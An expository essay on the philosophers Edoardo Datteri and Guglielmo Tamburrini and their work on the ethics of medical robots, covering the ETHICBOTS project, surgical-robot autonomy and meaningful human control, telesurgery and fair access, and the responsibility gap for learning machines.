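# Edoardo Datteri and Guglielmo Tamburrini on the ethics of health care robotics

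## The two authors, the ETHICBOTS project and the 2009 chapter

Edoardo Datteri and Guglielmo Tamburrini are Italian philosophers of science who wrote together on the ethics of medical robots, which operate on patients, retrain weakened limbs, replace lost ones, or help disabled and elderly people with daily life. Their chapter "Ethical reflections on health care robotics" appeared in 2009. It belongs to roboethics, the applied ethics of designing, making and using robots, a field named only five years earlier. Both had recently worked on ETHICBOTS, an EU-funded project on the ethics of human interaction with robots, bionic devices and software agents. Tamburrini coordinated the project from Naples.

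### Two philosophers among roboticists

Tamburrini received his doctorate in philosophy from Columbia University in 1987 and became professor of the philosophy of science and technology at the University of Naples Federico II. He has retired from that post, according to the Nexa Center, the Turin research centre where he is a fellow. In 2014 the regional parliament of Tuscany awarded him its Giulio Preti Prize for contributing to the dialogue between science, philosophy and democracy. His public work now mostly concerns military AI and arms control.

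Datteri, born in 1977, came to the ethics of robotics through laboratory work. After a philosophy degree at Pisa, he worked from 2002 to 2005 with roboticists at the Scuola Superiore Sant'Anna, also in Pisa, where he helped implement models of hand-eye coordination on humanoid robots. In his curriculum vitae, Datteri (2025) lists a share in a Japanese patent for a grasping method in which the robot uses predictions to monitor its success. He completed his doctorate at Pisa in 2006 with a thesis titled "Biorobotics and scientific method", held a research fellowship in the physics department at Naples from 2005 to 2007, and is now a full professor at the University of Milano-Bicocca. On his laboratory's website, he lists roboethics among his past research topics.

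Datteri first worked on ethics in 2004, when he co-wrote two documents on ethical and social issues for NEUROBOTICS, an EU project that combined neuroscience and robotics. He also helped provide the further justification that reviewers had requested for the project's work on invasive cortical interfaces, which connect a machine directly to the brain. He had already published on robots with Tamburrini. The earliest joint paper in his publication list is "Adaptable semi-autonomy in personal robots" (2001), which they wrote with engineers.

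Their main common interest, though, was in robots as scientific instruments. Biologists sometimes test an idea about an animal by building the idea into a machine. Suppose a researcher thinks that an insect finds a singing mate by turning towards whichever ear receives the louder sound. She can fix two microphones to a wheeled robot, program the rule, and watch whether the robot reaches a loudspeaker along a path like the insect's. If it does, the rule gains some support. If it does not, the rule may be wrong, but the wheels may also have slipped or a wall may have produced an echo.

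Datteri and Tamburrini (2007), in *Biorobotic Experiments for the Discovery of Biological Mechanisms*, examined what it takes to do such an experiment well. The researcher has to translate a description of the animal's mechanism into a description of the robot's, and decide which features of the robot stand for something in the animal and which are only implementation details (the wheels, in the case just imagined). She also has to run calibration trials beforehand and watch the surroundings for disturbances that could interfere with either sort of feature. At each step she makes assumptions, which Datteri and Tamburrini call background hypotheses, and her result bears on the animal only if they hold.

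In an earlier article, *Machine Experiments and Theoretical Modelling*, Tamburrini and Datteri (2005) traced the method to cybernetics, the mid-twentieth-century study of control in animals and machines. They defended using real machines in real environments over simulated ones. A simulated room, for example, contains only the echoes that its programmer thought to include. They also discussed *ceteris paribus* ("other things being equal") clauses, which implicitly qualify most claims about how a system behaves. In a conference paper, *Bio-robotic experiments and scientific method*, Datteri and Tamburrini (2006) addressed the related problem of how to identify the boundary conditions within which an animal or a robot behaves regularly.

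A mistake about boundary conditions spoils an experiment in a laboratory, but in a hospital it can hurt someone. The designer of a rehabilitation robot relies on beliefs about how patients' muscles and joints respond, and the designer of a surgical robot on beliefs about how tissue moves. Neither can prove these beliefs for every future patient. An unproved belief on which a robot's design or learning depends is called a background assumption. Datteri and Tamburrini had spent years looking for such assumptions in scientific robots before they looked for them in medical ones. Datteri's *The methods of biorobotics* (2021) still asked under what auxiliary assumptions anyone may safely draw conclusions about living things from robots.

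### Roboethics in Europe, 2004 to 2006

The field they joined was small and largely Italian in origin. Gianmarco Veruggio, a roboticist at the National Research Council in Genoa, coined the word "roboethics". IRI's *Roboethics*, a history kept by a robotics institute in Barcelona, dates the word to 2002. It became the field's name at the First International Symposium on Roboethics, which brought together engineers, philosophers, lawyers, sociologists and theologians in Sanremo in January and February 2004. Tamburrini was bringing the philosophy of science into roboethics almost from the start. A year after the symposium, he and the philosopher Roberto Cordeschi spoke on "Roboethics and Scientific Method" at a roboethics workshop held during the main international robotics conference, in Barcelona.

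EURON, a European network of robotics researchers, made the first attempt to map the field. It funded a Roboethics Atelier, a week of debate among about fifty people in February 2006 that produced the EURON Roboethics Roadmap. According to Veruggio and Operto's *Roboethics* (2006), the roadmap covered only about the next ten years and set aside robot consciousness, free will and dignity as premature. It dealt with the ethics of the people who design, manufacture and use robots, and left any "artificial ethics" inside the machine for later. Datteri and Tamburrini's medical ethics fits within the same limits, since it concerns what people may do with robots that exist or soon will.

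The Roadmap also recommended the precautionary principle, under which people should take measures against a threat of serious harm even before science has fully established cause and effect. The principle is a little hard to apply in medicine, where withholding a treatment can also do harm. Veruggio and Operto's own list of questions includes how to weigh a technology's risks against its possible benefits.

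An international workshop called "Ethics of Human Interaction with Robotic, Bionic, and AI Systems: Concepts and Policies" took place in Naples on 17 and 18 October 2006. The ETHICBOTS project funded the workshop, and Datteri and Tamburrini helped to organise it and edited the book of abstracts.

### How ETHICBOTS worked

ETHICBOTS stands for "Emerging Technoethics of Human Interaction with Communication, Bionic, and robOTic systems". The project opened with a meeting in Naples on 26 November 2005. IRI says it ended in April 2008, while Datteri's curriculum vitae says November 2007. The later date seems more likely, because the project's last reports are dated 2008.

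The partners came from several countries and from disciplines that seldom work together. Contributors to the project's reports included the philosopher Rafael Capurro, the anthropologist Daniela Cerqui, the roboticists Cecilia Laschi and Thomas Christaller, Veruggio, and Kevin Warwick, a British cyberneticist known for having electrodes implanted in his own arm. Datteri helped Tamburrini run the project, edited its report on method with him, and programmed its public website.

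CORDIS, the European Commission's database of funded research, lists three kinds of integration between people and machines that the consortium set out to study. Human-softbot integration joins a person to a software agent, a program that acts for them on a computer or network. Non-invasive human-robot integration puts autonomous robots where people live and work, such as an assistive robot that fetches things for an elderly man in his flat. Physical, invasive integration connects a device to the body. A medical example is a prosthetic hand wired to the nerves of the forearm. Health care robotics therefore fell under two of the project's headings, which may be one reason it deserved its own chapter.

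The consortium could not study everything, so it judged the urgency of an ethical problem by how soon the technology would be in use (imminence), whether it raised questions that older technologies did not (novelty), and how far its effects would spread through society (social pervasiveness). Medical robots ranked high on imminence because surgeons were already operating with them. Their novelty is more open to dispute, because hospitals have long used machines that can fail.

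In *ETHICBOTS*, Tamburrini (2005) describes the project's plan to survey the state of the art, choose case studies from the survey, analyse the ethical issues in each, and pass the results to the EU. According to CORDIS, the project aimed to shift attention from limiting research to encouraging and guiding responsible research.

Members of the consortium approached ethics in two ways. One started from individual rights, as listed in the Charter of Fundamental Rights of the European Union, which the EU's institutions had proclaimed in 2000 and which became legally binding only in December 2009. An analyst taking this approach asks which of these rights a robot's use could promote or damage, and looks for conflicts among them. The other approach was social and political criticism of technology. Its practitioners ask who wants a given robot, who pays for it, and how its makers view human beings.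 They may well conclude that the problem lies in the research programme and that safeguards for individual users will not solve it. In health care, someone who starts from rights will ask whether an old woman consented to a care robot and whether it is safe for her, while a critic of technology will also ask why nobody is available to look after her.

The project ended with two long reports, both by Weber, Capurro and colleagues (2008). *Techno-Ethical Case-Studies in Robotics, Bionics, and Related AI Agent Technologies* (Deliverable D5) collected the cases. *Ethically Motivated Recommendations for EU Policies and Regulations concerning Robotics* (D6) addressed the European institutions. The University of Paderborn's catalogue credits both to the same ten people, including Datteri and Tamburrini. Because D5 involved so many people and two schools of ethics, it is evidence of what the pair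 thought only in the parts they wrote.

### The chapter in *Ethics and Robotics*

People around the project also produced a book, *Ethics and Robotics* (Capurro and Nagenborg, 2009), which contains a short introduction and nine essays. Three consecutive essays deal with war and weapons. In the first essay of the book, Peter Asaro asks what we should want from a robot ethic. In the last, Capurro (2009) offers reflections he had tried out at ETHICBOTS meetings, including some on the psychoanalytic side of robots. An Italian version of these reflections had called robots masks of human desire. Datteri and Tamburrini's chapter, on pages 35 to 48, is the only one with health care in its title.

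Tamburrini also wrote a second essay in the volume, on his own, titled *Robot ethics: a view from the philosophy of science* (2009). In it he asks what the study of scientific method can contribute to the ethics of robots. He looks at engineers' models of how a robot interacts with its environment, and at models of robots that learn, and applies both to questions of autonomy and responsibility. Presumably he takes this approach because whether a person can answer for what a robot does depends partly on whether she could have predicted it, and how well anyone can predict a robot depends on models and their assumptions.

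The chapter *Ethical reflections on healthcare robotics* (Datteri and Tamburrini, 2009) begins with the fast growth of robotics in the last two decades of the twentieth century and surveys the resulting robots for surgery, diagnosis, rehabilitation, prosthetics, and assistance to disabled and elderly people. Its abstract lists four ethical concerns: autonomy, responsibility, fair access to medical resources, and the protection of people's physical and mental integrity.

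The chapter's four issues all appear in earlier work. Integrity, autonomy and accountability were on the ETHICBOTS list of crucial issues, along with economic and social discrimination, and Veruggio and Operto had written about fair access to technological resources in general. The chapter also shows the Charter's influence. Article 3 of the Charter protects a person's physical and mental integrity in nearly the same words as the abstract, Article 35 concerns access to health care, and Datteri and Tamburrini list "fundamental rights" among their five keywords. The chapter therefore seems to belong to the rights-based side of the project. Its four issues do not include privacy, which Tamburrini listed in his own essay.

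The University of Naples repository holds no copy of the chapter, and the two-sentence abstract does not show how Datteri and Tamburrini ranked their concerns, which robots they used as examples or what they recommended. Their arguments on these matters appear in related works, such as the ETHICBOTS reports and the articles each wrote separately or with others. Those works are good evidence of what the two men thought in these years, but weaker evidence of what they wrote in the chapter.

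### Autonomy and responsibility in medical terms

"Autonomy" and "responsibility" each cover more than one idea, and arguments about medical robots go wrong quickly when the ideas run together.

Robot autonomy is the degree to which a robot carries out a task without human direction. A tele-operated surgical robot, whose instruments follow the movements of a surgeon at a console, has very little. A robot that cuts a cavity in a bone by itself, following a plan the surgeon approved, has more. Patient autonomy is a patient's ability to decide and act for herself. A woman who can feed herself again with a robotic arm after a spinal injury has gained some. Robot autonomy can increase or reduce patient autonomy. A wheelchair that steers around obstacles on its own may let a nearly blind man go out alone, but it reduces his autonomy if it stops him from going down a ramp he knows well.

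Moral responsibility means being open to blame for an outcome. Liability is a duty to compensate for harm, and it can hold without blame, which is why some writers also call it objective responsibility. If a part inside a surgical robot breaks during an operation and injures the patient, the manufacturer may owe her compensation even though no inspection could have revealed the flaw and nobody there did anything wrong. A surgeon who had noticed the robot's arm trembling that morning and carried on anyway would be to blame, regardless of who paid the compensation. The distinction matters most when blame is hard to assign, especially in the so-called responsibility gap, where a machine causes harm and nobody can rightly be held responsible.

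Responsibility can also be retrospective or prospective. Retrospective responsibility concerns who answers for harm that has already happened. If a patient falls while training in a walking robot, for example, the hospital has to find out whether the therapist, the manufacturer or its own maintenance staff must answer for it. Prospective responsibility, in Datteri's use of the term, concerns whether it is ethically acceptable to deploy a given robot for a given task. The hospital faces this question when it considers buying the walking robot for people recovering from a stroke. In 2006, Veruggio and Operto had already asked, without using these terms, under what conditions deployment is acceptable and, separately, how to assign responsibility if harm results.

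Datteri took up the prospective question in a 2013 article on the long-term effects of human-robot interaction, using as his example the Lokomat, a robot that moves patients' legs on a treadmill. Answering the question requires predicting how months of contact with a machine will affect a human body, and such a prediction rests on background assumptions about the machine and the patient.

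## Safety, autonomy and fair access: is a medical robot only a tool?

If a medical robot were only an instrument, deciding whether to deploy it would be fairly easy, since hospitals have long experience of judging instruments. In 2004 the heart surgeons Wimmer-Greinecker and colleagues described the da Vinci and ZEUS surgical systems as mere tele-manipulators. On this view, the surgeon operates and the machine only carries her movements to the patient.

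### The case for calling it a tool

A surgeon using da Vinci sits at a console, watches a magnified image from a camera inside the patient, and moves a pair of handles. A computer uses her movements to control thin instruments that enter the body through small cuts. With motion scaling, five centimetres at the handle may become one centimetre at the instrument's tip. Tremor filtering removes the small, fast shaking that every human hand has.

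*Autonomy in surgical robots and its meaningful human control* (Ficuciello et al., 2019), which Tamburrini wrote with three engineers and a surgeon, gives the best argument that a machine can alter a surgeon's movements and still be only a tool. Ficuciello and her co-authors argue that scaling and filtering the movements only bring the result closer to what the surgeon intended. The surgeon can see whether they do so and has time to react if they do not. Systems like da Vinci therefore perform no part of an operation on their own, and the co-authors find no substantive problem about responsibility in their use.

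Patuzzo, Balistreri and colleagues (2023), in *Is a robot surgeon with AI the ideal surgeon?*, apply similar reasoning to malfunctions. If an instrument does not follow the surgeon's command, they treat this as a technical error. The manufacturer or maintenance staff may be legally liable, but the error raises no ethical question about the robot's decisions, because the robot had not made any.

### Faults, learning and plans

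Datteri had drafted a reply to the tele-manipulator view years earlier, in the introduction to surgical robots in Deliverable D5, the ETHICBOTS case studies by Weber and colleagues. He pointed out that faults, unforeseen conditions and network failures can all break the link between the surgeon's hand and the instrument. He also noted that some surgical robots learn. The voice control of AESOP, a robotic arm that holds the camera during keyhole surgery, adapts to the surgeon who uses it. He added that learning may also prove necessary in robots that follow a surgical plan, such as PROBOT, a robot for prostate surgery. Once PROBOT has started on its plan, the surgeon can stop it or change its speed.

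Do these reasons show that surgical robots have some autonomy, or only that they are unreliable? *The Role of Humans in Surgery Automation* (Fosch-Villaronga, Khanna and colleagues, 2022) uses a definition of autonomy from the International Organization for Standardization, under which a robot must not only act without human direction but also perform a particular task based on its current state and what it senses.

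Most faults do not make a robot autonomous by this test. In a recent Chinese trial of remote surgery, a piece of equipment crushed a connecting cable before the patient was ready for anaesthesia, and the team had to postpone the operation for three days. An arm that drifts because of a worn joint moves without human direction, but it is not performing a task. Unforeseen conditions are a little harder to classify. Suppose engineers have programmed a robot to freeze whenever two of its sensors disagree, and this happens while the surgeon is closing a bleeding vessel. The robot has then acted on what it sensed, against the surgeon's wishes. This is a very small degree of autonomy, but it could matter a good deal to the patient.

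AESOP's voice control does not make it autonomous either, since the surgeon still chooses every movement of the camera. But because the robot learns to recognize the surgeon's voice, its manufacturer cannot predict exactly which sounds will move the arm in a given operating room. Prediction is harder still for robots that learn more than a voice.

PROBOT does pass, because the surgeon approves a plan and the robot does the cutting. Much like a train driver, she can stop or slow the robot but cannot steer it. But PROBOT is a different sort of machine from da Vinci, which weakens Datteri's reply. His example shows that some surgical robots are more than tele-manipulators, and Wimmer-Greinecker and colleagues could have accepted that without changing their description of da Vinci and ZEUS.

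The argument from faults still matters because patients care about control, and calling da Vinci a tool does not establish that the surgeon controls everything that happens. A car is only a tool, for example, but a driver whose brakes are failing is not in control of it.

Another objection to the tool view does not depend on autonomy or faults. Haltaufderheide, Pfisterer-Heise and colleagues (2024), in *The ethical landscape of robot-assisted surgery*, reviewed 66 publications and found that some describe the machines as tools, while others describe them as mediators that stand between surgeon and patient and change what each can do. For example, the surgeon no longer touches the patient, and over the years she may lose the manual skill she would need if the robot failed. The reviewers recommend using both descriptions, depending on the purpose, which seems right. Treating the robot as a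 tool is usually enough to find out who cut an artery during a da Vinci operation, but it is less useful for deciding how to train surgeons.

Training is one of the more worrying safety problems in the review. Surgeons typically need 5 to 20 robotic operations to become proficient, and the full learning curve may take 100 to 250. A study of 42 American training policies, which the reviewers cite, found that hospitals required an average of about three cases before giving a surgeon initial credentials. A robot that follows the surgeon's hand perfectly will also reproduce an inexperienced surgeon's mistakes. The evidence that robots benefit patients is also weaker than their wide use suggests, because many of the trials were small and many of the researchers had financial ties to the industry.

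### Remote surgery and poor countries

If the robot only transmits the surgeon's movements, the console can in principle be anywhere. In 2001 the French surgeon Jacques Marescaux, working from New York, removed the gallbladder of a patient in Strasbourg using a robot controlled over an undersea cable. Enthusiasts hoped that such remote operations, known as telesurgery, would bring specialists to places that had none. The introduction in D5 cites the cost of the transatlantic operation as a reason to doubt that poor countries would benefit. A hospital that cannot afford a surgeon probably cannot afford a robot and a fast, dependable connection.

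For a long time, events supported this doubt. In *Exploring the potential role of telesurgery in the Middle East*, Gamal, Jaber and colleagues (2025) report that telesurgery made little progress in the two decades after 2001, and they blame prohibitive costs, poor connections, complicated regulation and undeveloped infrastructure.

The technology has since improved a great deal. Wang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of urological telesurgery compared with local surgery*, report the first randomised trial. They assigned 72 patients with prostate or kidney tumours to a surgeon in the same hospital or to one between 1,000 and 2,800 kilometres away. Signals took between 20 and 48 thousandths of a second, on average, to travel there and back. All 32 remote operations that took place succeeded, and the local surgeons, who had a spare console ready beside the patient, never had to take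 over. The trial's one failure, the crushed cable, happened in the local surgery group.

This is reassuring about the network failures that worried Datteri, but 32 operations are too few to rule out rare ones. Even with no failures in that many operations, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 9 per cent, at the usual level of confidence. Wang and colleagues also set a generous standard, deciding in advance to accept telesurgery as no worse than local surgery if it lowered the chance of success by less than ten percentage points. They had no earlier trial to guide them.

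Distance may now matter less than the quality of the connection. The Chinese hospitals used dedicated lines from two telecommunications companies. *Telesurgery in prostate cancer*, a review, describes an operation over only 52 kilometres, on a 5G mobile network, in which the delay averaged 140 milliseconds and once reached 464. The surgeons completed it safely, but a patient might reasonably prefer a more distant surgeon with a better connection.

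It is unclear whether any of this helps poor countries. According to *Emerging technologies in thoracic surgery*, the patient's hospital must have a compatible robot, a skilled assistant at the bedside, an anaesthetist and a trained team. Underserved places usually lack these. The hospital in Kuwait that took part in an operation from Shanghai was not short of surgeons. It had already performed more than 2,000 robotic operations of its own, according to *The Path to Global Equity in Surgical Care*.

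The robots also remain expensive. *Laparoscopic Colorectal Surgery in the Era of Robotics* puts the price of one at 1.5 to 2.5 million dollars, plus 100,000 to 200,000 dollars a year for maintenance. It also puts the cost of each operation at 1.3 to 2 times that of ordinary keyhole surgery. According to *Robotic surgery for rectal cancer in 2026*, robotic surgery will remain practically out of reach in low- and middle-income countries for the foreseeable future.

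Surgeons have, however, carried out two remote prostate operations on patients in Angola, which *The evolution of radical prostatectomy* presents as a sign of what telesurgery could offer regions with few resources. *Redefining Surgical Collaboration* describes an operation on a patient in Porto Alegre, Brazil, in which a surgeon in Luanda, the Angolan capital, worked remotely with an experienced local team. All three operations depended on a well-equipped hospital at the patient's end.

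The case for telesurgery is stronger in countries that already own robots but have too few experts. Wang and colleagues note that China's best hospitals are in its large cities, so patients from elsewhere face long waits, long journeys and extra expense. Telesurgery could spare them some of this, although the trial did not measure costs. Brazil is in a similar position, but *Implementation and preliminary clinical application of a robotic thoracic telesurgery program* lists budgets, liability between hospitals and the lack of a specific regulatory pathway as obstacles there. The doubt raised in D5 therefore remains well founded for the poorest countries but is weaker for middle-income ones.

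Fair access also depends on what a patient loses by going without the robot. Some authors reviewed by Haltaufderheide and colleagues argue that justice requires wide access to robotic surgery only if its benefits outweigh its costs. If a robot gives no better results than a surgeon with ordinary keyhole instruments, a hospital does no great wrong by letting richer patients pay extra for it. Access to telesurgery may be a serious question of justice in a remote province, where the alternative is an inexperienced surgeon or none.

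### Patient autonomy

A tool can also increase or reduce a patient's control over his life. In surgery the issue is mostly consent. One study in the review found that patients thought it essential to know whether their surgeon was performing a procedure for the first time, and most authors agree that surgeons should disclose their experience with the robot. Haltaufderheide and colleagues object that doctors do not usually report their inexperience with other techniques, so anyone who wants a special rule for robots must justify it. Patients also have views about the machines. Nine of the 72 people in the Chinese trial withdrew, which the investigators attributed to a lack of confidence in Chinese-made robots and in telesurgery. Most of the nine chose da Vinci instead.

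Brain-computer interfaces raise the issue more sharply. Tamburrini co-wrote the D5 case study on these devices, which record electrical activity in the brain and translate it into commands. A person who can neither move nor speak may use them to select letters on a screen or drive a wheelchair, which can greatly increase the patient's autonomy.

A robot controlled by brain signals usually has more autonomy. The signals are noisy, and the software has to learn which patterns go with which commands for each user. A man may be able to signal "left" and little else, so his wheelchair has to steer itself around the table. It would be perverse to object that the wheelchair is then no longer a mere tool.

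Errors are harder to accept when a paralysed patient relies on an interface to communicate. If AESOP misrecognised a surgeon's command, she could repeat it or push the arm aside. A patient whose interface registers "yes" when he meant "no" may have no other way to correct it, and the question may have been whether he agrees to an operation. Doctors who rely on such an answer should at least ask again, in different words and on another day.

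Jutta Weber's case study in D5 sets out the dispute over care robots, which may restore independence to old and disabled people or may replace human contact. A robot that lifts a woman out of bed lets her get up when she likes, without waiting for a care worker at nine. But if the town council then cancels the nine o'clock visit, she may lose the only conversation of her day. The same robot can lead to either outcome depending on the council's budget, so safety testing cannot determine which will happen.

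This is less of a worry for surgical patients than for old people, who may live with a care robot for years. Several authors in the review by Haltaufderheide and colleagues worry that a surgeon at a distant console may come to treat the patient as an object. But the reviewers found fairly little concern overall, partly because the distance may last no longer than the operation.

### Levels of autonomy and meaningful human control

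By 2019, the question of whether surgical robots are tools had become too coarse. Ficuciello and colleagues used a six-level scale of robot autonomy that other researchers had proposed in 2017, and asked what a surgeon must be able to do at each level to have real control.

| Level | What the robot does | Example | What control requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Follows the surgeon's hands | da Vinci | Seeing the result and correcting it |
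| 1 | Guides or restricts her movements | Software that keeps an instrument out of a forbidden area | Time and information to override the robot |
| 2 | Performs a task she has chosen | STAR, stitching a pig's intestine | Watching closely and stopping the robot if necessary |
| 3 | Generates a plan | CyberKnife, a radiosurgery robot | Understanding the plan before approving it |
| 4 | Performs a whole operation under supervision | None in 2019 | |
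| 5 | Performs a whole operation unsupervised | None in 2019 | |

PROBOT fits best at level 2 because it has a plan and a stop button. The old dispute looks less deep on this scale, because the heart surgeons were describing level 0 while Datteri's best example was at level 2.

The idea of meaningful human control comes from the debate about autonomous weapons. In 2013 the campaign group Article 36 observed that a person who presses a fire button whenever a light comes on, knowing nothing else, does not meaningfully control the weapon. A surgeon who approves whatever plan appears on her screen is in much the same position. To have meaningful control, she needs enough time and information to judge the plan, and she must resist the tendency to trust the machine over her own judgement.

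Ficuciello and colleagues add that robots at the same level of autonomy can need very different amounts of supervision. At level 1, a surgeon can mark the forbidden area herself, or machine-learning software can identify it, in which case she has to check it more often. At level 2, bone keeps its shape while a robot such as ROBODOC mills it, but the intestine that STAR stitches shifts with every breath, so STAR's supervisor has to watch for more unexpected events. In tests on an anaesthetised pig, STAR stitched intestine better than expert surgeons by several measures, although it needed fluorescent markers in the tissue to guide it.

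Human control of a surgical robot can conflict with the patient's good. One reason to automate microsurgery, such as joining blood vessels a millimetre or so wide, is that many patients need it and few surgeons can do it. A robot might let less experienced surgeons offer the operation. But if only an expert can tell when the robot is going wrong, less experienced surgeons cannot supervise it properly, and the operation still depends on the few experts. Ficuciello and colleagues ask whether special training could solve this problem and leave the question open. The loss of manual skill makes the problem harder, because a surgeon who has watched robots stitch for ten years may no longer be good at taking over.

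The principle of human control is harder to defend in emergencies. If a blood vessel bursts in the brain, a robot might one day be able to stop the bleeding before a surgeon could approve its plan. For such cases, the 2019 paper suggests a new level of autonomy between 3 and 4, at which a robot would plan and carry out a narrow task without waiting for permission. This is a large exception to human control, but it is hard to justify letting a patient bleed to preserve that control. Ficuciello, Hamedani and Tamburrini (2024) again discuss the tension between control and benefit in microsurgery and emergencies in *Meaningful human control of increasingly autonomous robots for surgery*.

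Fully autonomous surgical robots raise the problem of cost again. Some engineers hope these robots will bring good surgery to remote areas. Ficuciello and colleagues reply that they may be so expensive that only the rich will have them, along with astronauts and wounded soldiers whom no surgeon can reach. D5 had made a similar argument about telesurgery.

They also thought in 2019 that levels 4 and 5 were unlikely in the foreseeable future, which already looks too cautious. In July 2025 a team at Johns Hopkins University reported that a robot had clipped and cut the vessel and duct of all eight gallbladders it was tested on. This is a central phase of the operation Marescaux had performed across the Atlantic. The robot performed only this phase, and the gallbladders came from dead pigs, so it did not have to cope with breathing or bleeding. But it was working on soft tissue, and it had learned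 the task from recorded demonstrations.

The team used a research version of da Vinci. Wimmer-Greinecker and colleagues had called its arms a mere tele-manipulator, but they now worked without a surgeon's hands on the console. Whether such a machine is only a tool therefore depends largely on its software. A person could still correct the robot by speaking to it, much as surgeons once spoke to AESOP. This may not amount to meaningful control during surgery on a living patient, because a supervisor can correct a mistake only if she sees it coming, and she might not be able to check why software trained on demonstrations acts as it does.

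## Who answers when a robot causes harm?

A robot that has learned to operate from recordings may one day cut the wrong duct in a living patient. Andreas Matthias, in *The responsibility gap* (2004), argued that society cannot justly hold anyone responsible for some of the harm that learning machines cause. Marino and Tamburrini (2006), in *Learning robots and human responsibility*, set out his argument in four steps:

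1. The programmers, manufacturers and users of a learning robot may be unable to predict what it will do in normal use.
2. None of them, therefore, fully controls the chain of events that leads from building the robot to the harm.
3. A person is responsible for something only if she has control over it. This is the control requirement.
4. None of them, therefore, is responsible for the harm, and since there are no other candidates, nobody is.

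Matthias starts from ordinary machines, which come with an operating manual. If the machine does what the manual describes, the operator is responsible for the results, because she knew what it would do. If it does something else, the manufacturer is responsible. Nobody can write such a manual for a machine that keeps learning after it is sold. One of Matthias's examples is a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower. One day it leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer can reply that the lift had changed its own settings by then.

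Matthias's medical example is a program that learns to find lung cancer cells in biopsy images. Its designers made it very unlikely to miss a cancer, but as a result it sometimes diagnoses cancer in healthy people. Matthias thinks the programmer did the best he could and is not to blame for a false diagnosis. An expert can't check every result either, because the program is meant for places that have no expert.

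### What nobody can promise about a learning robot

Tamburrini and his co-authors accept that nobody can fully predict how a learning robot will behave. Matthias had stressed that engineers cannot read what a neural network has learned. Marino and Tamburrini instead ask what machine learning theory can guarantee, starting with one of its most demanding standards, probably approximately correct (PAC) learning.

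Suppose a hospital's delivery robot must learn to tell whether a person is standing in its way. Its engineers give it random pictures labelled "person" or "no person", and it picks a rule that fits them. The rule is approximately correct if it is wrong in only a small share of new cases, say 2 per cent. The engineers cannot be certain of getting such a rule, because the random pictures may happen to be misleading, but they can keep the chance of failure low, say 1 per cent. A problem is PAC-learnable if some learner can meet both targets, however strict, with a reasonable amount of data and computing.

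In the simplest case, the robot chooses among *H* candidate rules, one of which is exactly right, and picks any rule that fits all its examples. It then needs at most (ln *H* + ln(1/*δ*)) / *ε* examples, where *ε* is the acceptable share of errors and *δ* is the acceptable chance that unrepresentative examples lead it to a rule that exceeds that share. With 1,000 candidate rules and the figures above, 576 pictures are enough.

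The guarantee holds only if the robot's new cases come from the same source as its training pictures, in the same proportions. A hospital doesn't meet this condition, because the people the robot sees there change over time. If the engineers took their pictures in summer, the robot will first encounter visitors in heavy coats in December, and a year later the hospital may open a children's ward. The engineers must also assume that every label is correct and that one of the candidate rules is close to the right one. Marino and Tamburrini point out that this last assumption is hard to check, using the example of a machine that learns to recognise tigers. Nobody can write down the exact rule that separates pictures of tigers from all other pictures, so nobody can tell how close the candidates are to it.

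These are background assumptions like those Datteri and Tamburrini had found in robot experiments on animal behaviour. In *Learning robots interacting with humans*, Santoro, Marino and Tamburrini (2008) attribute the limits on predicting and controlling learning robots to these assumptions, which they call conjectural.

Marino and Tamburrini add that some simple-looking problems are provably not PAC-learnable, such as learning a rule of the form "either A and B, or C and D". This example is weaker than it looks, because the proof covers only learners that must state their answer in that same form, and it relies on an unproved assumption about the limits of computing. Their better point is that a PAC guarantee limits how often a robot errs but not how bad the errors are. The delivery robot's 2 per cent of errors might be harmless, such as mistaking coat stands for people, or dangerous, such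 as mistaking toddlers for furniture.

Most practical learning methods come with weaker assurances. Engineers usually hold back some examples, test the trained machine on them, and treat a good score as evidence that it will do well in future. But a machine can overfit, which means that it fits both sets of examples too closely and picks up accidental patterns that do not hold elsewhere. In one set of experiments that Marino and Tamburrini cite, overfitting cut the accuracy of a standard learning program by 10 to 25 per cent on most problems. More testing helps, but engineers still have to assume that their examples represent cases nobody has seen yet. Justifying that assumption is the problem of induction, which philosophers have not solved for human beings either.

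### Liability without control

Marino and Tamburrini disagree with Matthias about the control requirement. They accept that it usually governs moral responsibility, but deny that it governs liability. Courts have long dealt with harm whose causes are hard to trace and for which nobody is clearly to blame. They may order parents to pay for damage done by their children, pet owners for damage done by their animals, and factory owners for damage done by their workers. Producers pay on the principle *ubi commoda, ibi incommoda*, that whoever takes the benefits should also bear the burdens. So if the delivery robot knocks a patient over, a court need not find someone who could have foreseen it. Lawmakers can decide in advance which risks society will tolerate and who will compensate the victims.

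The comparison with producers is closer than the one with parents. Marino and Tamburrini describe parents as paying when they have failed to educate or supervise their children properly, which is a kind of fault and presupposes some control. Producers can owe compensation simply for having sold the product and profited from it.

Matthias had already granted some of this. He says a manufacturer might be responsible for selling a learning lift without proper warnings, and that insurance and taxation spread the cost of accidents that are nobody's fault. He finds a gap in the law as well as in morality partly because he chooses to treat legal and moral responsibility together. He also rejects statistics as an answer, because knowing that 97 per cent of lifts run almost perfectly does not rule out a failure in any one of them. This is a fair point about blame, but an insurer does not need to know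 which lift will fail, and a manufacturer that knows roughly how many will fail can set money aside.

Datteri took a slightly different line in *Ética y robótica* (Fabris, Bartolommei and Datteri 2008), written with two philosophers from Pisa. They distinguish direct from indirect responsibility. They agree that people have less control over learning robots, and so less direct responsibility. But a robot's "choices" always fall within limits set by its hardware and software, so its builders and programmers remain indirectly responsible for them. The user is also indirectly responsible, having accepted the conditions of use. This seems true, but it does not show that any of these people deserves blame when a particular patient gets hurt.

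### Is compensation enough?

Marino and Tamburrini concede that their reply does not address moral responsibility. They write that any gap that follows from the control requirement "concerns moral responsibility ascriptions only". Yet they conclude the article by saying that there are no responsibility gaps at all. This goes further than their argument, because a rule about who pays does not show that anyone is morally to blame.

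Suppose a learning robot kills a woman on a hospital ward. Everyone who built, tested and used it took reasonable care, and the manufacturer's insurer pays her husband promptly. Those who believe in a responsibility gap think something is still missing, because the husband cannot ask anyone to admit a wrong and perhaps nobody can tell him why the robot moved. A company that only has to pay compensation may also come to treat deaths as a running cost. In 2007 the philosopher Robert Sparrow concluded that it is wrong to use autonomous weapons in war if nobody can justly be held responsible for the deaths they cause.

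Blaming the robot would not help. In *When Doctors and AI Interact*, Verdicchio and Perin (2022) argue that only humans are moral agents, because AI systems lack autonomy and sentience in the relevant sense.

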